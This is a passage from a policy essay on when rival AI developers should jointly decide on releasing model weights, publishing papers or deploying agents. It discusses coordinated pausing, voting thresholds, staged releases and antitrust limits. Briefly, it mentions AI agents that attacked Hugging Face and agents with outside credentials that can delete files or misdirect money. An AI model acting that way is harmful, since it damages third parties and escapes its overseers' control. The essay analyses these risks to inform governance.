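The companies came closest to a collective commitment with the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the signatories as President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and NVIDIA. The accord is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety.

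Audits could reveal that a company is ignoring its own rules, but five companies with good auditors would still decide separately whether to publish, so the unilateralist's curse would remain. The accord also has no Chinese signatories.

Earlier that month, Dario Amodei had asked for more in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators working inside several companies could collect much of the evidence needed for a joint decision, but neither company offered its rivals a say in its releases.

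An older proposal, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023), treats irreversible release differently. It suggests that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause whenever a model fails. The developer would notify the others, who would also stop developing and releasing similar models. Everyone would resume only after the developer had analysed the danger and put adequate precautions in place.

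Developers would also have to restrict access to similar models they had already released. Alaga and Schuett point out that this is impossible with published weights, so they say participants should not publish the weights of frontier models, though they support open release for the vast majority of other models. During a pause, participants would also stop publishing related research. This is the only provision in these rules and proposals that covers techniques.

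A standing ban on publishing frontier weights would be simpler than a joint vote on each model, and it would remove the chance of a mistaken approval. But it would also block beneficial releases, and companies that rely on open models for revenue would have little reason to join.

Like the pooled tests described earlier, the proposed pause would let one developer's discovery protect against the others' mistakes, but one developer's false alarm would also stop them all. If each of five companies had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, there would be a 23% chance of at least one unnecessary pause that year.

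Companies could resume work after a false alarm, but the alarm could still be expensive if pauses were long or the list of "similar" models were broad. Alaga and Schuett leave the definition of similarity and the danger threshold open. They argue that such an intrusive measure may be appropriate only where remedies after the event would be insufficient, which is close to limiting it to irreversible harm.

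AI developers could pause work voluntarily under public pressure, by agreement with one another, under contracts with a shared auditor, or because the law requires it. Agreements among competitors to stop work could violate antitrust law, which forbids companies from agreeing to restrict competition. A shared auditor might reduce this problem by testing each company's models and warning the others, so that rivals don't have to negotiate directly. Each contract would have to allow the auditor to tell the other companies about a failed test.

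## How should the line for joint decisions be drawn?

Official bodies in Britain and the United States regard restricting the publication of frontier weights as one of the strongest safeguards available. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to use it. Four tests could separate the decisions rival developers should make together from those each can make alone.

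### Four tests

One test is whether the developer alone can end other people's access within a stated time, which includes the time needed to notice the problem and switch the model off. A developer that hosts its own model can usually meet a limit of a few days, unless a partner may refuse to shut the model down or customers depend on it too heavily.

A step should require a joint decision if it could plausibly cause a catastrophe, with most of the harm falling on outsiders. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe would serve as a starting point. Harm to outsiders matters here because a company that would bear most of the loss itself already has a reason to be careful.

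The word "plausibly" matters because developers can seldom prove that a model is safe. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

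How dangerous a model is also depends on who gets it and what they can do to it. Zhang describes potential attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. If a developer names the attackers it has in mind, rivals can check its assessment more easily. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get from it after further training. A model would therefore cross a danger threshold at a lower measured ability if the developer plans to publish the weights. Tse and colleagues also consider how well society could withstand misuse. For example, a model with biological skills is less dangerous where companies that make DNA must check their customers' orders.

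One test is whether people would soon get an equivalent capability anyway. Only adequate substitutes from outside the agreement count, because members can agree to hold back their own. Commey suggests that a developer list each affected group and its chance of getting the capability with and without the model's release.

Delaying an action would bring useful information if the developers have a test to run or a limited trial to watch. A delay can also help if defenders have specific work to finish. Without such a plan, it mainly postpones the action's benefits.

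### The rule

The answers about recall, harm and substitutes combine into a rough estimate of what a mistaken release would add. Let *h* be the harm from misuse each month, *R* the number of months until the developer can end access, and *S* the number of months until an outsider publishes a substitute. The added harm is about

*H* = *h* × min(*R*, *S*).

In the invented units used earlier, a majority vote was worth holding if a harmful release would cause more than about 16 units of harm. Suppose misuse causes 2 units a month. A hosted model that the developer withdraws after two and a half months adds 5 units, so the developer can decide alone. If the developer publishes the weights, *R* is practically unlimited, so *S* determines the added harm. The release adds 8 units if an outsider would match the model in four months and 24 if it would take a year, so only the longer gap would justify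 a vote.

Suppose misuse of a hosted model could cause 10 units of harm a day. If withdrawal takes three days, a mistake adds 30 units, and the developers should decide together even though the model never leaves its developer's servers.

These considerations imply that developers should decide a step jointly if a mistake could cause catastrophic harm to outsiders before the developer can end access or an outsider supplies a substitute. If more time would bring useful information, they may delay the step until a stated date. Otherwise, they should vote at once, since pooling their existing judgements still reduces the unilateralist's curse. Individual developers should decide all other steps themselves.

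No existing law or company policy contains this rule. It combines the arguments about mistaken release, the value of waiting and the speed of rivals. Duseja proposes a similar explicit threshold for society as a whole, beyond which advance safeguards should supplement remedies after the event, but he applies it to misinformation, defamation and job losses.

The rule can't cover harm that nobody chooses, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, so dangerous tests need common conditions instead of votes.

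### Twelve actions

The table applies the tests to a model with dangerous cyber or biological abilities that no outsider is likely to match for a year. The exception is the small open-weight model, which already has available equivalents.

| Action | Can the developer end access alone? | Could outsiders suffer a catastrophe? | Substitute soon? | Would time help? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
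| System-prompt change | Yes, within hours | Very unlikely | Not relevant | Little | Developer |
| Safety update to a hosted model | Yes | Unlikely | Not relevant | Little, and delay leaves a fault in place | Developer |
| New hosted model | Yes, if customers have a tested alternative | Possible | No | Yes, through a limited trial | Developer |
| Wider hosted access to dangerous capabilities | Yes, but users keep what they have obtained | Possible | No | Yes | Developer, or jointly if harm could outrun withdrawal |
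| Gated release of weights | Only if no copy escapes | Possible | No | Yes | Jointly above an agreed leak risk |
| Weights placed with a cloud partner | Yes, if the partner must obey | Possible after a theft | No | A little | Developer, if it has tested the shutdown |
| Small open-weight release | No | Unlikely | Already available | Little | Developer |
| Frontier open-weight release | No | Possible | No | Yes | Jointly |
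| Paper with a full training recipe | No | Depends on the technique | Often | Sometimes | Jointly if it gives others a dangerous ability |
| Agent with outside credentials | Yes, but some effects remain | Usually unlikely | Not relevant | Yes, through small trials | Developer, within agreed limits |
| Internal agent test with internet access | Yes, but some effects remain | Possible | Not relevant | Yes | Developer, under common conditions |
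| Deletion of weights | No one else has access | No | Not relevant | Little | Developer |

### Hard cases

Wider hosted access is hard to classify because some abilities, such as finding software flaws, give users results they keep after losing access. A developer can reduce this risk by admitting customers in small groups, which limits how much anyone can extract before the developer notices. Opening such abilities to everyone at once may require a joint decision.

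Placing weights with a cloud partner differs from a gated release because the partner normally runs the model for the developer's customers and has agreed to switch it off on request. The same transfer can become hard to reverse when the recipient wants protection against withdrawal. Commey describes a US national-security memorandum of June 2026 under which government agencies must prevent vendors from unilaterally disabling or materially changing systems that their missions depend on. This is sensible for an army, which can't risk losing its software during an operation. But a developer that hands over weights on those terms can no longer recall them alone, so it should count the agency as a recipient in a gated release and judge the chance of a leak by the agency's security.

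Publishing a full training recipe is as permanent as publishing weights, but someone still has to do the training. The recipe mainly helps the few organisations that can afford that, and many of them would find the technique within months. Most papers would therefore not require a joint decision. The exception is a paper describing a method that cheaply gives a dangerous ability to models people already have, because the method could work on every suitable open-weight model at once.

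*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) offers an argument for sharing more. In its model, laboratories develop AI faster than they would if they coordinated, partly because each wants to win. If every laboratory published its discoveries at once, all would work from the same frontier and slow to the coordinated pace. This is a good reason not to treat secrecy as the safe default for techniques. But the result concerns the speed of development rather than misuse, and it requires every laboratory to publish. A company that publishes alone gives away its lead without ending the race, so simultaneous publication would itself need a joint decision.

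An agent with credentials for outside systems can delete a customer's files or send money to the wrong account. Such losses can be permanent, but they are usually local, and contracts and liability already give the developer a reason to prevent them. An agent with access to thousands of organisations, or to equipment such as power networks, is more dangerous. Developers could agree on limits for these agents, such as a maximum number of systems that one group of agents may change before a person checks the results.

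### List, threshold or judgement

Developers could apply the tests to each step, but a company that changes its products every week needs a quicker method. They could instead draw up a fixed list of steps that always need approval, require approval whenever a model exceeds a capability threshold, or let each company judge its own cases.

A fixed list of actions is easy to follow and leaves little room for interpretation. But a rule such as "any publication of weights" includes hundreds of small models that pose no unusual danger, and it omits papers and dangerous forms of hosted access.

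A capability threshold is more closely tied to what makes a model dangerous. Commey calls it "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule", because two equally capable models may need different treatment if only one has substitutes or if defenders can respond faster to one than the other. A threshold that ignores how a model is released also covers hosted models that the developer could withdraw.

Thresholds can go out of date quickly. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Within months of the veto, DeepSeek had built R1 on a model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. They conclude that a regulator should define frontier models and update the definition, since a legislature has to pass a new bill to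 change a threshold. A group of developers could likewise set a date for revising its threshold.

Judging case by case avoids both problems if the people judging understand the model and have time to think. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that companies make these decisions under growing time pressure, and that AI tools can produce safety documents that look coherent even if nobody involved understands the system. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the safety argument, predict what would happen if conditions changed, and say what they do not understand. The researchers worked through two scenarios, one about a fictional robotics company, but have not yet tested whether the method reveals how much real decision-makers understand.

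To compare the rules, suppose that in one year five developers between them make 200 small changes to hosted models and release 30 new ones. They also publish 20 small open-weight models and 3 frontier ones, make 5 gated releases, and write 10 papers with full training recipes. Of these 268 steps, 5 meet the rule for a joint decision: the 3 frontier open-weight releases, 1 large gated release and 1 paper.

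As before, each review causes a loss of 1 unit through delay and lost competition. Each of the 5 steps that goes ahead without review results in about 6 units of expected harm that a vote would have prevented. This is the earlier figure for a permanent release with 100 units at stake.

| Rule | Reviews a year | Unnecessary reviews | Necessary reviews missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No joint reviews | 0 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
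| Review every step | 268 | 263 | 0 | 268 |
| Fixed list: all open-weight and gated releases | 28 | 24 | 1 | 34 |
| Capability threshold: all releases of models above it | 17 | 13 | 1 | 23 |
| Each developer judges its own steps | About 6 | About 3 | 2 | About 18 |
| List and threshold together | 7 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

The capability threshold is assumed to cover 12 of the hosted models, the 3 frontier open-weight models and 2 gated releases. Under case-by-case judgement, developers refer 60% of the steps that need review and 1% of those that don't. The combined rule applies only if a developer shares the weights or full recipe of a model above the threshold, so it covers the 3 open-weight releases, the 2 gated releases and 2 papers.

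In this example, the broad fixed list is slightly worse than having no joint reviews, because 24 of its 28 reviews are wasted. Case-by-case judgement does better than the capability threshold if developers refer at least 39% of the steps that need review. The 39% figure is probably too low, because developers who fail to refer a release will tend to be those who are too optimistic about it. The releases they miss would then be more harmful than average, and the unilateralist's curse would apply again to the decision to ask for review.

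The combined rule does well partly because the example puts the rule's threshold in the right place. If the threshold missed 2 of the 5 necessary steps, the total cost would rise to 17, about the same as with case-by-case judgement. Seven reviews a year is roughly one every seven weeks, so a few permanent staff could prepare them.

A sensible arrangement would use the list and threshold to decide which steps developers must report, and the four tests to decide which of those need a vote. Developers should also be able to refer a step that neither the list nor the threshold covers, such as wider access to an unusually dangerous hosted model.

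### Splitting a step to avoid review

A developer can divide one large step into several small ones. Suppose publishing a model together with its tools and training recipe would cause 40 units of harm, but the developer publishes it in four parts that each add 10. Each part is below the threshold of 16, so none needs a vote. If reviewers add up the harm from everything published over the past year, the second part brings the total to 20 and triggers a vote.

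Parts released separately may also be more dangerous together than their individual totals suggest. A developer could publish a model just below the threshold and, a month later, training data that pushes it above. Reviewers should therefore ask what someone could do with everything the developer has made available, together with anything available from other companies. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of a model whenever there is a material change in its training data, later training, design, use of tools or form of release.

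Winter and Bullock point out that companies are unsure when changing an existing model creates a new one under the EU AI Act. If joint decisions were required only for new models, a company might call every model an update. Basing the requirement on measured ability would avoid this dispute, because a large gain would count whatever the company called the model.

But if every earlier release counted indefinitely, a developer that had published one strong model would soon need approval for each minor correction. Safety fixes that add no dangerous ability should be exempt. Reviewers could compare other releases with a fixed baseline that the group updates at agreed times.

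A company can also change the rule itself. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares versions of developers' safety frameworks and finds that one developer dropped a commitment to external research and government access without mentioning it in its list of changes. Another openly changed its response to "high" risk from not releasing a model to releasing it with safeguards. The open change is easier to criticise, but it could have the larger effect. Members of a joint agreement should be able to change its thresholds only by the same vote they use for releases, and should publish each change before it takes effect. Otherwise a company that expected to lose a vote could raise its own threshold.

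Companies might also use an affiliate or a partner to publish what they could not publish themselves. Contracts can require anyone who receives the weights to accept the same rule, but this works only while the recipient fears being sued.

### Making a step less final

Developers can often avoid a difficult vote by turning a permanent step into a series of reversible ones. Tse and colleagues sort releases into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can publish the weights of a green-zone model with standard precautions. If a model is in the yellow zone, they release it in stages, offer hosted access or give access to vetted researchers. If it is in the red zone, they suspend the release.

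Z.AI, which helped to write the framework, released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners examined it in controlled settings, then other users got access through an API, and Z.AI published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave partners time to find problems while Z.AI could still respond. But a staged release protects the public only if some result would make the developer stop before the final stage.

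Release stages can also be too short. According to Commey, Moonshot offered hosted access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before publishing the weights. That is enough time to notice an obvious fault, but probably not to learn what determined attackers could do. Before hosted access begins, the developer should write down what it wants to learn, how many users it needs and which findings would lead it to keep the weights private.

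Some benefits of openness don't require publication. Commey suggests that operators of critical infrastructure keep a vetted model, which need not be public, on their own machines in case hosted models refuse to examine real attack code. Alternatively, a provider could run an emergency service for identified responders, with permission for each case, secure records and a later review. Testing these arrangements before an emergency would weaken one of the best arguments for publishing a dangerous model. But neither would help a volunteer who maintains software alone and can't get onto the approved list.

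If developers delay a release, the delay needs an end date. The release should go ahead on that date unless a majority votes to extend the delay because of new evidence or an unfinished test. Under the earlier voting figures, if any one of five developers can extend the delay of a beneficial release, the chance of an extension at each vote is 67%, so the releasing developer can expect about two extensions. If an extension needs a majority, the chance is about 6%.

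Economic models are little help in setting the length of the delay. In Commey's baseline case, the best period of early access for defenders is 1.72 years, but the model caps it at two years, and Commey warns against treating the result as a recommendation. It is better to tie the date to work that people can check, such as tested repairs for a list of widely used programs. Commey also lists events that should reopen a decision, including new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, and defenders' failure to put promised protections in place.

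### Developers outside the agreement

An outsider may publish an equivalent model while the members wait. The agreement then prevents harm only during the lag before the outsider's release, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful the model is. With the earlier figures, a vote is justified if the harm during the lag would exceed about 16 units. That is about 4 units a month for a four-month lag and about 2.3 for a seven-month lag. Since the measured lags are between three and seven months, the rule would leave many open-weight releases alone and apply mainly to unusually dangerous ones.

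An outsider's release should trigger a new vote instead of ending the agreement automatically, because the outsider's model may be weaker at the dangerous task or too expensive for most attackers to run. If it is a true substitute, the members should release their models promptly, since further delay would hurt their users without protecting anyone.

Leaders can sometimes hold back even if some followers don't. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, one possible outcome is that the firm in front pauses at a chosen distance beyond what is safe while the one behind keeps racing. The leader resumes when either safety research or its rival catches up. The model concerns the speed of development, but it suggests that a leader can wait for about as long as its lead lasts.

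Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms see each other's abilities only after a delay, because a firm that breaks its word can build a larger lead before the other responds. Members would therefore need to report strong internal models as well as planned releases. They could also invite outside companies to exchange the same reports without joining the votes. This would ask less of those companies and still give members warning of a substitute.

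American companies would also need confidence that these exchanges were legal. Winter and Bullock suggest antitrust safe harbours, rules that let laboratories share specified safety information without breaking competition law. An agreement to hold back a product goes further than their proposal and would probably need explicit government permission.

### What delay costs

Delay can do permanent harm. For example, Winter and Bullock argue that regulation made nuclear power too expensive, and that cheaper nuclear power would probably have prevented hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. Regulators could count accidents at power stations, but few people attributed deaths from coal smoke to the failure to build nuclear plants.

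In the earlier example, early access to a published model was worth 10 units a year, and a majority vote prevented about 6 units of expected harm for each permanent release. A three-month review is worthwhile because it loses only 2.5 units, but a review of more than about seven months would lose more than the vote prevents. During an epidemic, when early access might be worth 25 units a year, even three months would be slightly too long. The procedure therefore needs an overall time limit for ordinary cases and an emergency route that gives an answer in days.

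These figures also show why the nuclear example is a warning more about permanent rules than about short delays. The losses that Winter and Bullock describe built up over decades. A rule with an end date and about seven reviews a year could do much less damage, if its members let it expire on that date.

### Does the rule favour closed developers?

Under the rule, a company that keeps its weights private can usually release its best model without asking anyone, and a company that publishes its weights often can't. Critics can fairly say this helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at the expense of Meta or Moonshot. The rule treats these companies differently because they differ in what they can undo, but that doesn't help a smaller firm whose business depends on publishing.

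Companies that publish model weights and companies that keep them closed each profit from their own approach, so neither is a neutral judge of the other's releases. Suppose that a release is beneficial, that each of five voters would judge it correctly 80% of the time, and that two of them always oppose open weights because they profit from closed models. The release passes only if the other three all judge it correctly, which has a probability of 0.8^3, or about 51%. The vote would wrongly block it 49% of the time, compared with 6% if everyone voted honestly. Members with a clear commercial interest in refusal should give evidence but not vote. Independent evaluators could take their places, provided they also have no ties to companies that profit from publishing weights.

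The rule should also apply to irreversible steps by closed developers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a company that had kept the model private, so shared conditions for dangerous tests would mostly constrain companies like it. Including those conditions in an agreement would give open-weight developers more reason to join. Tse and colleagues add that published models can make society more resilient, because defenders can adapt them and respond without waiting for a provider. Reviewers who counted only the dangers of publication would refuse too often.

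### Keeping options open without heavy rules

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, would avoid most binding restrictions for now. They reason that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution could arrive within ten years, and that its effects are very uncertain. Governments have often regulated new technologies badly when they tried to predict them. But governments also need years to hire experts and set up secure ways of handling information, so they can't wait until the danger is obvious to start.

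Under "radical optionality", governments would spend heavily on the ability to regulate while imposing few restrictions. They would require reports from developers, protect employees who reveal dangers, pay for independent testing and write rules that take effect only after a specified event. Its proponents estimate that an abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

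Bullock (2026) acknowledges the libertarian worry that a government with new powers may imagine problems that call for them. He can't promise that officials will never abuse these powers, or that people will agree on when to use them. He still expects companies to benefit, because without these powers the government would be unprepared if the public suddenly demanded regulation.

The argument is strong for hosted models. If reports reveal a danger, the government can still act, and the companies have lost little in the meantime. It is weaker for publishing frontier weights, because the developer's decision removes an option the government is trying to keep. Winter and Bullock themselves observe that releasing a model like Mythos Preview to the public without warning would probably have been legal, though it might have caused significant harm.

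An if-then rule could cover this gap without restricting anything else. Developers would report planned releases of frontier weights from the start, perhaps 60 days in advance, but they would have to hold a joint vote only if a model crossed an agreed capability threshold. Until then, each company would only have to file a few reports a year. The developers would have to agree on the threshold and the voting procedure before any model reached it, since 60 days is too short to negotiate them with a company that is ready to publish.
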